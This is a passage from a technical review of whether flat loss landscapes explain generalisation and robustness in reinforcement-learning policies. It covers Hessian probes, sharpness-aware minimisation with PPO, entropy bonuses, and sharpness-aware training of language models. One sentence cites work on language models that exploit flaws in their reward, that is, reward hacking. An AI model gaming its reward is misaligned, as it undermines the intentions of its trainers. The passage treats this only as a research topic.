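Razin and colleagues also proved a weaker result for random systems, which covers only the first gradient step and requires extremely small steps, but their simulations showed substantial benefits after full training. They then trained neural networks with ReLU units to balance a pendulum and to fly a simulated quadcopter to a target. Both systems fall when left alone, so early in training the agents encounter states lower than their starting ones. The trained networks performed almost perfectly from lower starting heights that had not been used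 as starting points in training.

### From one matrix to a deep network

Several parts of the exact solution depend on the policy being a single matrix. One is that every minimum has the same curvature, which is no longer true with two layers. For a policy with two weights in sequence and the cost $\tfrac12(1 + w_1 w_2)^2$, the settings $(1, -1)$ and $(10, -0.1)$ produce the same action in every state, but their largest curvatures are 2 and about 100. In a deep network, two minima can therefore differ in sharpness without differing in behaviour, and minima that generalise differently may or may not differ in sharpness.

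The frozen components don't carry over directly either. A hidden unit in a ReLU network helps determine the response to many observations, so training on one level can change what the agent does with features it has never seen. *Training Dynamics and Induced Preconditioning of ReLU Policy Gradient for Scalar LQR* (2026) analyses a ReLU policy for a one-dimensional state. Even in this simple case, the network scales the effective update to the policy by a factor that depends on the current weights. *Some remarks on gradient dominance and LQR policy optimization* (2025) reports that stacked linear layers can, in a certain sense, speed up convergence to the best LQR policy compared with a single matrix. Both results concern training on one known problem, not performance on new levels.

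The linear problem also leaves out most of what makes games hard. The agent doesn't need to explore, the best action is a linear function of the observation, and the invariant features always occupy the same positions. One can still test the role of initialisation in a game by training the same network on the same levels from starting weights of several sizes, keeping only the runs that master the training levels, and comparing their returns on new levels.

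## Landscapes measured around trained networks

In the linear problem, one can write down the Hessian. With a deep network, researchers have to change the weights of a trained policy and measure how its return changes. Interest in these measurements comes partly from supervised learning, where people often expect flat solutions to generalise better. However, most measurements on policies concern training stability or robustness to noise and changed physics, and few involve unseen levels.

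### Slices, eigenvalues and random noise

The simplest probe is a slice through the landscape. The experimenter picks a direction $d$ in parameter space, moves the weights $w$ along it and plots the return $R(w+\alpha d)$ against the distance $\alpha$. Two directions give a surface. Small steps both ways from the trained policy also give estimates of slope and curvature, with $g$ the gradient and $H$ the Hessian:

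$$R(w+\alpha d) - R(w-\alpha d) \approx 2\alpha\, g^\top d, \qquad R(w+\alpha d) + R(w-\alpha d) - 2R(w) \approx \alpha^2\, d^\top H d.$$

The direction can be random or follow the policy gradient. Random directions easily miss the sharpest part of the landscape. Suppose a network has 10,000 parameters, with a curvature of 15,000 along one direction and 0 along every direction perpendicular to it. The average curvature along a random direction is 1.5, so most random slices would look almost flat.

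The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian gives the curvature in the sharpest direction. A program can find it without computing the whole matrix by repeatedly multiplying a random vector $v$ by the Hessian, which turns $v$ towards that direction. Each multiplication needs only two gradients, because $Hv \approx [g(w+hv) - g(w)]/h$ for small $h$.

Researchers also add random noise to all the weights and average the change in return. For small noise with standard deviation $s$, the average change is about $\tfrac12 s^2$ times the sum of all the curvatures. This average can rank solutions differently from the largest eigenvalue. The largest eigenvalue is higher for a solution with curvature 100 in a single direction than for one with curvature 1 in 1,000 directions, but noise does ten times as much damage to the second solution.

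### Why returns are hard to map

A classifier's loss on a fixed data set can be computed exactly, whereas a policy's return must be estimated by averaging noisy results over episodes. In the earlier CoinRun example, the standard error over 100 episodes was about 0.49. The curvature formula combines three such averages and counts the middle one twice, so its error is about 1.2. With $\alpha = 0.1$, dividing by $\alpha^2$ increases the error to about 120, so the probe would miss any curvature much smaller than that. For this reason, Song, Du and Jackson (2019), in *An Empirical Study on Hyperparameters and their Interdependence for RL Generalization*, considered landscape plots too computationally demanding for CoinRun and tracked summary measures that required less computation.

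The data also change with the policy. To avoid playing new episodes for every setting of the weights, programs often calculate gradients and Hessians from a surrogate, such as PPO's clipped objective on a stored batch. Suppose new weights make the character jump later at a pit. The surrogate accounts for how good a late jump looked in the old data, but the return also depends on where the character lands and what it does next.

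*Are Deep Policy Gradient Algorithms Truly Policy Gradient Algorithms?* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) found that the surrogate's landscape often didn't match that of the true reward, so a step that improves one may not improve the other. At the sample sizes that algorithms normally use, the estimated gradients also correlated poorly with the true gradient. The surrogate's curvature therefore can't be taken as the return's curvature without a separate check.

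### Smoother landscapes from random actions

Many algorithms reward a policy for its entropy, a measure of how random its actions are. Researchers usually attributed the benefit to better exploration. *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization* (Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues, 2018) found that in some environments a more random policy also makes the optimisation landscape smoother. This smoothing connected separate local optima and allowed larger learning rates. The paper also found that optimisation remained difficult with exact gradients, so noisy gradient estimates weren't the only obstacle.

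Randomness in a policy can smooth a landscape. Consider a one-step task in which the agent chooses a number and earns 10 if it lies between 0 and 1. If the policy always outputs 1.5, it earns nothing, and a small change makes no difference, so the gradient is zero. If the policy adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, its expected return at 1.5 is 1.6 and rises as the policy moves towards the rewarded range, so the gradient is no longer zero. But the noise also lowers the best expected return from 10 to 6.8, unless the policy later becomes less random.

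### Cliffs and unstable neighbourhoods

*Cliff Diving* (Sullivan, Terry and colleagues, 2022) plotted the return around policies in 27 widely used environments. It often found cliffs along the policy gradient, where a small further step causes a large drop in expected return. A2C, a policy-gradient method without PPO's clipping, often stepped off these cliffs, while PPO avoided them. This fits the usual explanation of why PPO limits the size of its updates.

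In *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) measured the range of returns that a policy controlling a simulated robot might earn after a single further update. Popular algorithms passed through regions where this range was wide. Two policies that both earn 5,000 may therefore differ in stability, with one still earning about 5,000 after almost any update and the other sometimes collapsing. The researchers also found simple paths through parameter space from unstable policies to more stable ones.

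These studies help explain why training can fail suddenly, but they did not compare returns on training and unseen levels. A policy on a broad plateau could still have memorised its training levels.

### From flat rewards to robust actions

Lee and Yoon (2025), in *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning*, tried to connect flatness with robustness mathematically. They call a policy $E$-flat if its return stays the same whenever its weights move by a distance of at most $E$, and $\Delta$-robust if its return stays the same when every action shifts by at most $\Delta$.

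Their argument uses a policy that draws each action from a normal distribution with a fixed spread. A small change $\epsilon$ in the weights moves the mean action by about $M\epsilon$, where $M$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the mean action with respect to the weights. Moving the mean has the same effect as adding the shift to each sampled action. If the return survives the change in weights, it also survives the corresponding shift in actions. From this they conclude that

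$$\Delta \le \lVert M \rVert\, E + O(E^2).$$

This result is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because the inequality gives an upper bound on $\Delta$, while a guarantee of robustness needs a lower bound. Suppose a robot has two joints, $E = 0.01$, and a unit change in the weights can move the first joint's action by 10 but the second's by only 0.1. Flatness then covers shifts of up to 0.1 in the first joint but only 0.001 in the second. The formula gives only the 0.1 limit, so it doesn't show how small the covered range is for the second joint.

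The proof also covers only action shifts that a single change in the weights could produce across all states. Random noise can push an action one way at one time step and the other way at the next, even in nearly identical states. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adapts the result to language models that exploit flaws in their reward. It adds several assumptions, including that the Jacobian has full row rank, so that some change in the weights can produce any small shift in the action. This removes one gap in the argument, though the size of the guaranteed shift would still depend on the joint that responds least to the weights.

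### The sharpness-aware update

To find flatter policies, Lee and Yoon combined PPO with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Foret and colleagues had introduced for supervised learning in 2021. SAM first calculates the gradient of the loss, then moves the weights a distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest. It calculates a new gradient there, goes back to the original weights and applies the new gradient to them. With $g$ now the gradient of the loss and $\eta$ the learning rate, the update is

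$$\epsilon = \rho\,\frac{g(w)}{\lVert g(w)\rVert}, \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta\, g(w+\epsilon), \qquad g(w+\epsilon) \approx g(w) + \rho\,\frac{H g(w)}{\lVert g(w)\rVert}.$$

Adding a penalty of $\rho$ times the gradient's length to the loss would produce the same extra term, so SAM steers the weights away from places where the loss is steep. Here the loss is PPO's surrogate on a stored batch, so SAM flattens the surrogate directly but the return only indirectly, which makes the later measurements of return important.

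Lee and Yoon trained PPO agents with and without SAM on three simulated robots, five runs each. They then tested the fixed policies with random noise added to the actions (standard deviation 0.2), with a torso 1.2 times as heavy, or with friction reduced to 0.88 of its normal value. The table gives average returns.

| Robot | Change | PPO, original | PPO, changed | PPO with SAM, original | PPO with SAM, changed |
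|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Action noise | 4,758 | 1,469 | 6,523 | 4,949 |
| Hopper | Action noise | 3,217 | 1,467 | 3,766 | 2,312 |
| Walker2d | Action noise | 4,883 | 607 | 5,129 | 2,033 |
| HalfCheetah | Heavier torso | 4,837 | 3,865 | 6,562 | 6,210 |
| Hopper | Heavier torso | 3,215 | 1,556 | 3,499 | 3,508 |
| Walker2d | Heavier torso | 4,957 | 782 | 5,205 | 5,284 |
| HalfCheetah | Less friction | 4,723 | 4,774 | 6,562 | 6,539 |
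| Hopper | Less friction | 3,075 | 1,580 | 3,500 | 2,728 |
| Walker2d | Less friction | 4,996 | 4,756 | 5,073 | 5,134 |

With action noise, the SAM policies kept between 40% and 76% of their original return, compared with 12% to 46% for plain PPO. SAM also raised returns without noise, which may account for some of the difference. Two simpler tasks avoid this problem because both methods had the same return without noise. In CartPole, noise reduced PPO's return from 500 to 464 and SAM's from 500 to 481. In LunarLander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, returns fell from 200 to 175 for PPO and 188 for SAM.

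SAM made the landscape flatter. The largest eigenvalue fell from 15,193 to 276 on HalfCheetah, from 7,240 to 272 on Walker2d and from 131 to 81 on Hopper. But these values don't predict which robot's policy will lose the most return with a heavier torso. The plain PPO policy with the largest eigenvalue, on HalfCheetah, lost 20% of its return, while the one with the smallest, on Hopper, lost 52%. The robots have different dynamics and scales of return, so eigenvalues can be compared at most within a task.

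There are also ways to get this kind of robustness other than through flatness. Robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), which trains an agent against an opponent that disturbs it, lost no more than 2% of its return on Hopper and Walker2d with the heavier torso. SAM has the advantage of needing no opponent or model of the expected disturbance, but it does need a well-chosen $\rho$. On Hopper, 0.01 worked best, values of 0.005 or less helped little, and values of 0.05 or more made training unstable.

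Lee and Yoon also report that SAM improves TRPO, a predecessor of PPO. However, the published results for plain TRPO with a heavier torso and with reduced friction are identical to the PPO figures, so they probably contain a copying error and can't count as independent support.

Each agent was trained on one robot with one set of physics, so changing the mass or friction tests robustness to a shifted distribution, not the generalisation gap. Robustness to small errors could help on new levels if the agent's actions there were only slightly wrong, but it wouldn't help much in the earlier cart example, where a new encoding changed the push from −4 to +4.

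### Entropy and noisy observations

Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025), in *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether an entropy bonus makes policies more robust to errors in their observations. They trained agents to control two chaotic systems, the Lorenz system (three equations from a simplified model of convection) and the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation (which describes patterns such as unstable flame fronts). They trained ten PPO policies per system at each of five entropy settings. The entropy bonus shrank to zero over the first quarter of training, so all the agents finished with the same objective.

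Training used clean observations and testing added noise. A policy whose cost rises from 100 with clean observations to 150 with noisy ones has a relative loss of 0.5. On the Lorenz system, this loss tended to shrink as the initial entropy bonus increased. On the other system, it shrank up to a point and then grew again at the highest setting. The experimenters set the bonus themselves, so the results are evidence that early entropy affects robustness, but not that more entropy always helps.

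The researchers then looked for properties of the trained networks that followed the same pattern. One was the product of the norms of the weight matrices, which limits how sharply the policy can respond to a change in its input. This product fell as entropy increased on the Lorenz system, and fell and then rose on the other system. Less robust policies also tended to have a larger Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the action probabilities are to the weights. These are correlations across groups of policies, because the researchers did not change the norms or the Fisher information while keeping everything else fixed.

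The Fisher information is also an indirect measure of flatness. For a policy that adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each component of its mean action, the trace of the Fisher information matrix is the average of $\lVert M(s)\rVert^2/\sigma^2$ over states, where $\lVert M(s)\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of the Jacobian of the mean action. Doubling $\sigma$ therefore divides the trace by four, even if the mean action stays the same in every state. The formula also leaves out costs and rewards, so a policy with low Fisher information can still be close to a sharp drop in return.

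Regularisation may also make an agent robust for a reason unrelated to the flatness of the landscape over its weights. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (2021) proves that a policy optimal for a regularised objective is also optimal for a different reward, chosen by an adversary that is penalised for changing the original reward. For example, if an agent makes a single choice between actions worth 1 and 0, with an entropy weight of 1, the best regularised policy picks the better action 73% of the time. If entropy is measured relative to a uniform policy, the adversary's reward is 0.62 for both actions. Mixing the actions prepares the agent for a change in reward.

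### Similar gradients on training and test levels

Song, Du and Jackson measured something closer to generalisation. They compared the gradient on the training levels with the gradient on test levels, using the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos = \frac{g_{\text{train}}^\top g_{\text{test}}}{\lVert g_{\text{train}}\rVert\,\lVert g_{\text{test}}\rVert}.$$

This applies the idea of interference between states to two sets of levels. A small training step also helps on the test levels if the cosine is positive and hurts if it is negative.

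Their first task used a fixed recurrent network to simulate the dynamics, and only the starting state varied between environments. Randomly replacing or repeating some of the agent's actions raised gradient similarity and improved test performance. In CoinRun, they compared ordinary training against batch normalisation, random actions and altered images. Runs in which gradient similarity steadily declined did worse on test levels, and runs that ended with higher similarity tended to do better.

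The experimenters chose the regularisers, so differences between the groups show the effects of those choices. But the link between similarity and test performance is still a correlation, and PPO's surrogate biases the measured cosine. Measuring the cosine also requires test levels, so it can't predict the generalisation gap from training data alone. Anyone who uses it to choose settings needs another set of unused levels for the final test.

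Song, Du and Jackson also advise against tuning one setting at a time. In the simulated task, agents with a lower discount factor generalised better when the dynamics were deterministic, but a higher one was better when the dynamics were random. In CoinRun, larger batches unexpectedly made the gradient similarity more erratic when the agents took random actions. The researchers suggest that those agents were reaching sharp solutions, but they inferred this from the similarity and didn't measure the Hessian.

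### Norms, margins and a network that reads weights

In supervised learning, researchers have tried to predict generalisation from the size, or norm, of a network's weights and from its margins. A margin is the difference between the network's score for the correct answer and its highest score for a wrong one, usually divided by a measure of the weights' size. Norm-based measures mostly failed on the linear problem, and Song, Jiang and colleagues found that margins had little predictive value among the large networks they trained on CoinRun.

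Margins are difficult to measure in a game because its frames aren't labelled with the correct action. The experimenter can only measure the margin by which the policy prefers its chosen action to the alternatives, in states the policy itself visited. On an empty stretch, the policy may strongly prefer "right" for no good reason without losing any return, whereas a slight preference for the wrong action at a pit can end the episode. An average margin doesn't account for this difference.

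Moulin, Elbers and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging weights signals*, trained a separate network to predict an agent's return on unseen levels from its weights. They built one collection of agents for SimpleCrossing, a grid maze, and another, of 3,000 agents, for CoinRun. One version of the predictor took the weights themselves as input, arranged in an array like an image. The other took a few statistics for each layer, such as the variance and the largest weight. The table gives the correlation between predicted and measured returns.

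| Predictor | SimpleCrossing | CoinRun |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the raw weights | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Reads statistics of the weights | 0.89 | 0.57 |

The correlation of 0.57 in CoinRun means the predictions account for about a third of the variation between agents. Those agents had trained for only 150,000 steps on 20 levels, compared with 25 million steps in the usual Procgen protocol. Many may have barely learned the game, so the predictions may reflect how much an agent has learned rather than how well its learning transfers. Moulin and colleagues predict return on new levels, not the generalisation gap, and they don't report how accurate those predictions would have been from training return alone.

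They then added the predicted score to PPO's objective and trained 30 agents with this version and 30 with the ordinary one. The modified agents earned more reward on new levels throughout training in both environments. Because this is an intervention, it is stronger evidence than the correlations. But the predictor had learned from scores on hundreds of held-out levels, so the modified agents indirectly benefited from more levels than the ordinary ones. A fairer control would let the ordinary agents train on those levels too. A user with only the original training levels couldn't build the predictor.

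### Sharpness-aware training of language models

*Flat-RLVR* (Kim, Lee and Yoon, 2026) applied SAM to language models that learn from automatically checked answers, to preserve the variety of correct solutions. Ordinary training can make a model's most common correct solution much more likely and rare ones less likely. This shows up in Pass@K, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in K attempts. If a correct solution has probability 0.01, the model finds it within 256 attempts 92% of the time. If training cuts the probability to 0.001, this falls to 23%.

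The method applies SAM to GRPO and two of its variants, DAPO and CISPO. The models for mathematics were trained on 7,500 problems and tested on problems from five other sets. The last row shows a separate experiment on programming. All figures are percentages averaged over three runs.

| Model and algorithm | Pass@1, ordinary | Pass@1, with SAM | Pass@256, ordinary | Pass@256, with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
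| Qwen 1.5B, GRPO | 15.6 | 15.2 | 64.8 | 67.3 |
| Qwen 1.5B, DAPO | 16.3 | 16.3 | 65.2 | 68.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, CISPO | 15.7 | 15.6 | 65.5 | 68.5 |
| Llama 1B, GRPO | 6.5 | 6.5 | 48.4 | 50.4 |
| Llama 1B, DAPO | 6.7 | 6.4 | 47.9 | 49.1 |
| Llama 1B, CISPO | 6.7 | 6.6 | 47.4 | 48.7 |
| Qwen 3B, GRPO | 18.5 | 18.2 | 59.4 | 61.4 |
| Qwen Coder 1.5B, GRPO, programming | 56.7 | 54.5 | 85.6 | 89.6 |

Pass@256 rose in every comparison, while Pass@1 stayed level or fell slightly. The 95% confidence intervals for Pass@256 overlap in all seven mathematical comparisons, so the consistent direction is stronger evidence than any single gain. Adding noise to the weights also increased the model's loss by less, an average of 0.06 on a batch of training problems, down from 0.44.

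These gains hold on new problems of the same kind as those used in training. The programming model was trained on programming problems, so that experiment doesn't test whether mathematical training transfers to code. Before reinforcement learning, the programming model scored 42.3 on Pass@1 and 91.5 on Pass@256, so the SAM model lies between the original and the GRPO model on both measures. SAM may partly work simply by changing the original model less than ordinary GRPO does. Some of the mathematical results don't fit this pattern, since the 3B model with SAM had a higher Pass@256 than both the GRPO model and the original, which scored 60.8. Flat-RLVR also adjusts the gradients and scales $\rho$ by the difficulty of the problem, so the comparison with ordinary GRPO doesn't isolate the effect of SAM.

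In *Sharpness-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization via Probability Shaping*, Le, Ngo Van and colleagues (2025) instead gave less weight to tokens (words or pieces of words) in which the model had little confidence. Such tokens tend to produce large gradients. Raising a token's score changes its log-probability nine times as fast when its probability is 0.1 as when it is 0.9. They report that accuracy rose from 0.42 to 0.63 on logic puzzles and from 13.84% to 27.29% on questions that require tools. Without the corresponding training scores, these figures don't show whether the model generalised better or simply learned more.

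Le and colleagues justify the method with a bound on the loss for new questions from the same distribution. The bound is the sum of the worst training loss within a distance $\rho$ and a term that grows with the number of parameters. For a model with 3 billion parameters, 10,000 training samples and weights larger than $\rho$, that term is more than 1,800 times the constant the theorem uses for the scale of the loss. The bound is therefore uninformative at this size. A small gradient also doesn't imply a flat solution, because the gradient is zero at the bottom of even the sharpest valley.

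Researchers also perturb weights in smaller policies. *Robust Policy Gradient Optimization through Parameter Perturbation in Reinforcement Learning* perturbs the weights only while calculating an update, so the agent collects data with unperturbed weights. The stated aim is to smooth the landscape and prevent training from settling too early.

### Rescaling a network without changing the policy

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues raised a basic objection to using flatness as a sign of generalisation in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets* (2017). Multiplying all the weights into a ReLU unit by 10 and dividing the weights out of it by 10 doesn't change what the network does, but it can make the landscape around the weights much sharper.

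In the earlier two-layer policy, for example, the weights $(1, -1)$ and $(10, -0.1)$ give the same action in every state. Two such networks generalise equally well, so a difference in their sharpness can't be used to predict a difference in generalisation.

The same example shows why Lee and Yoon's formula needs the Jacobian. With an observation of 1, the Jacobian's size is about 1.4 for the first network and 10 for the rescaled one, but the rescaled network's weights can move only about a seventh as far before the action changes too much. The product of size and distance is nearly the same for both networks, so a large $E$ alone isn't evidence of robustness. The policies in their robot experiments used Tanh units, which don't allow this exact rescaling, so the objection applies more to their measure than to their observed returns.

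One response is to measure sharpness relative to the size of the weights. Filter normalisation does this in landscape plots by scaling each part of a random direction to match the size of the corresponding weights. ASAM, a variant of SAM, allows larger perturbations for larger weights. In the example, a 1% change in either weight changes the action by 1% in both networks, so rescaling no longer affects the measured sharpness.

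Adjusting for scale solves the measurement problem but doesn't show that flatness causes generalisation. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested scale-adjusted measures in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) and found that sharpness did not reliably predict generalisation in modern image and text classifiers. Sharpness often depended on training settings such as the learning rate, and in several cases sharper solutions did better on shifted data.

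### When the flattest solution fails

Even without rescaling, flat solutions can generalise badly. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness to Achieve Better Generalization*, found three cases in two-layer ReLU networks. In the first, the flattest solutions provably generalise. In the second, some of the flattest solutions don't generalise, and algorithms that minimise sharpness fail to find ones that do. In the third, some of the flattest solutions don't generalise, but the algorithms still find ones that do. Which case applies depends on the data and the network's architecture, including whether its units have a bias term.

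The third possibility, that an algorithm can seek flatness and generalise well without flatness being the reason, matters most for interpreting SAM. SAM changes the path training takes through parameter space as well as where it ends, and that path may favour useful features. Similarly, the perfect policies in the quadratic model are equally flat but generalise differently depending on the starting weights.

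*A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reports that image classifiers trained with weight penalties, altered images or SAM often ended in sharper minima than those trained without them, and often generalised better, contrary to the usual expectation that flatter minima generalise better. The paper argues that sharpness depends on the function a network has to learn. In reinforcement learning, a policy may need to change its action abruptly at the edge of a pit, and a smoother landscape would be no advantage if it came from ignoring the edge.

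Defenders of flatness can reply that flatter solutions may still tend to generalise better, even if these results show that they do not always do so. Policies that start from similar weights and train in similar ways may differ in sharpness for reasons that also affect generalisation. Testing whether this holds in reinforcement learning requires experiments that change more than how a finished network is described.

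### Correlations and interventions

An experiment can show that SAM improves robustness without showing that flatness caused the improvement. The table separates these claims and lists what each study tested.

| Claim | Evidence | Tested on new levels or problems? |
|---|---|---|
| More random policies have smoother landscapes in some tasks | Intervention on randomness | No |
| SAM makes robot policies more robust | Intervention on the update | No, tested with noise and changed physics |
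| Flatness causes that robustness | Correlation, with an incomplete proof | No |
| An early entropy bonus improves robustness | Intervention on the bonus | No, tested with observation noise |
| Low norms and Fisher information accompany robustness | Correlation | No |
| Similar training and test gradients accompany better test performance | Correlation | Yes |
| Weights predict return on new levels | Correlation | Yes |
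| Adding that prediction to PPO improves return | Intervention on the objective | Yes, but the predictor learned from held-out levels |
| Flat-RLVR finds more correct solutions | Intervention on several parts of training | Yes, on new problems of the trained kind |

A direct test for games would train agents on the same 500 CoinRun levels with ordinary PPO, with SAM, and with a control that moves the weights as far as SAM does, but in a random direction, before calculating the gradient. The experimenter would compare agents with equal training returns, measuring their sharpness in a way that rescaling the weights does not affect and testing them on new levels. If SAM scored higher on the new levels than both alternatives only when it also produced flatter policies, flatness would be a more plausible cause of the gain. If the gain appeared without a change in flatness, something else in the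 update would have to explain it.
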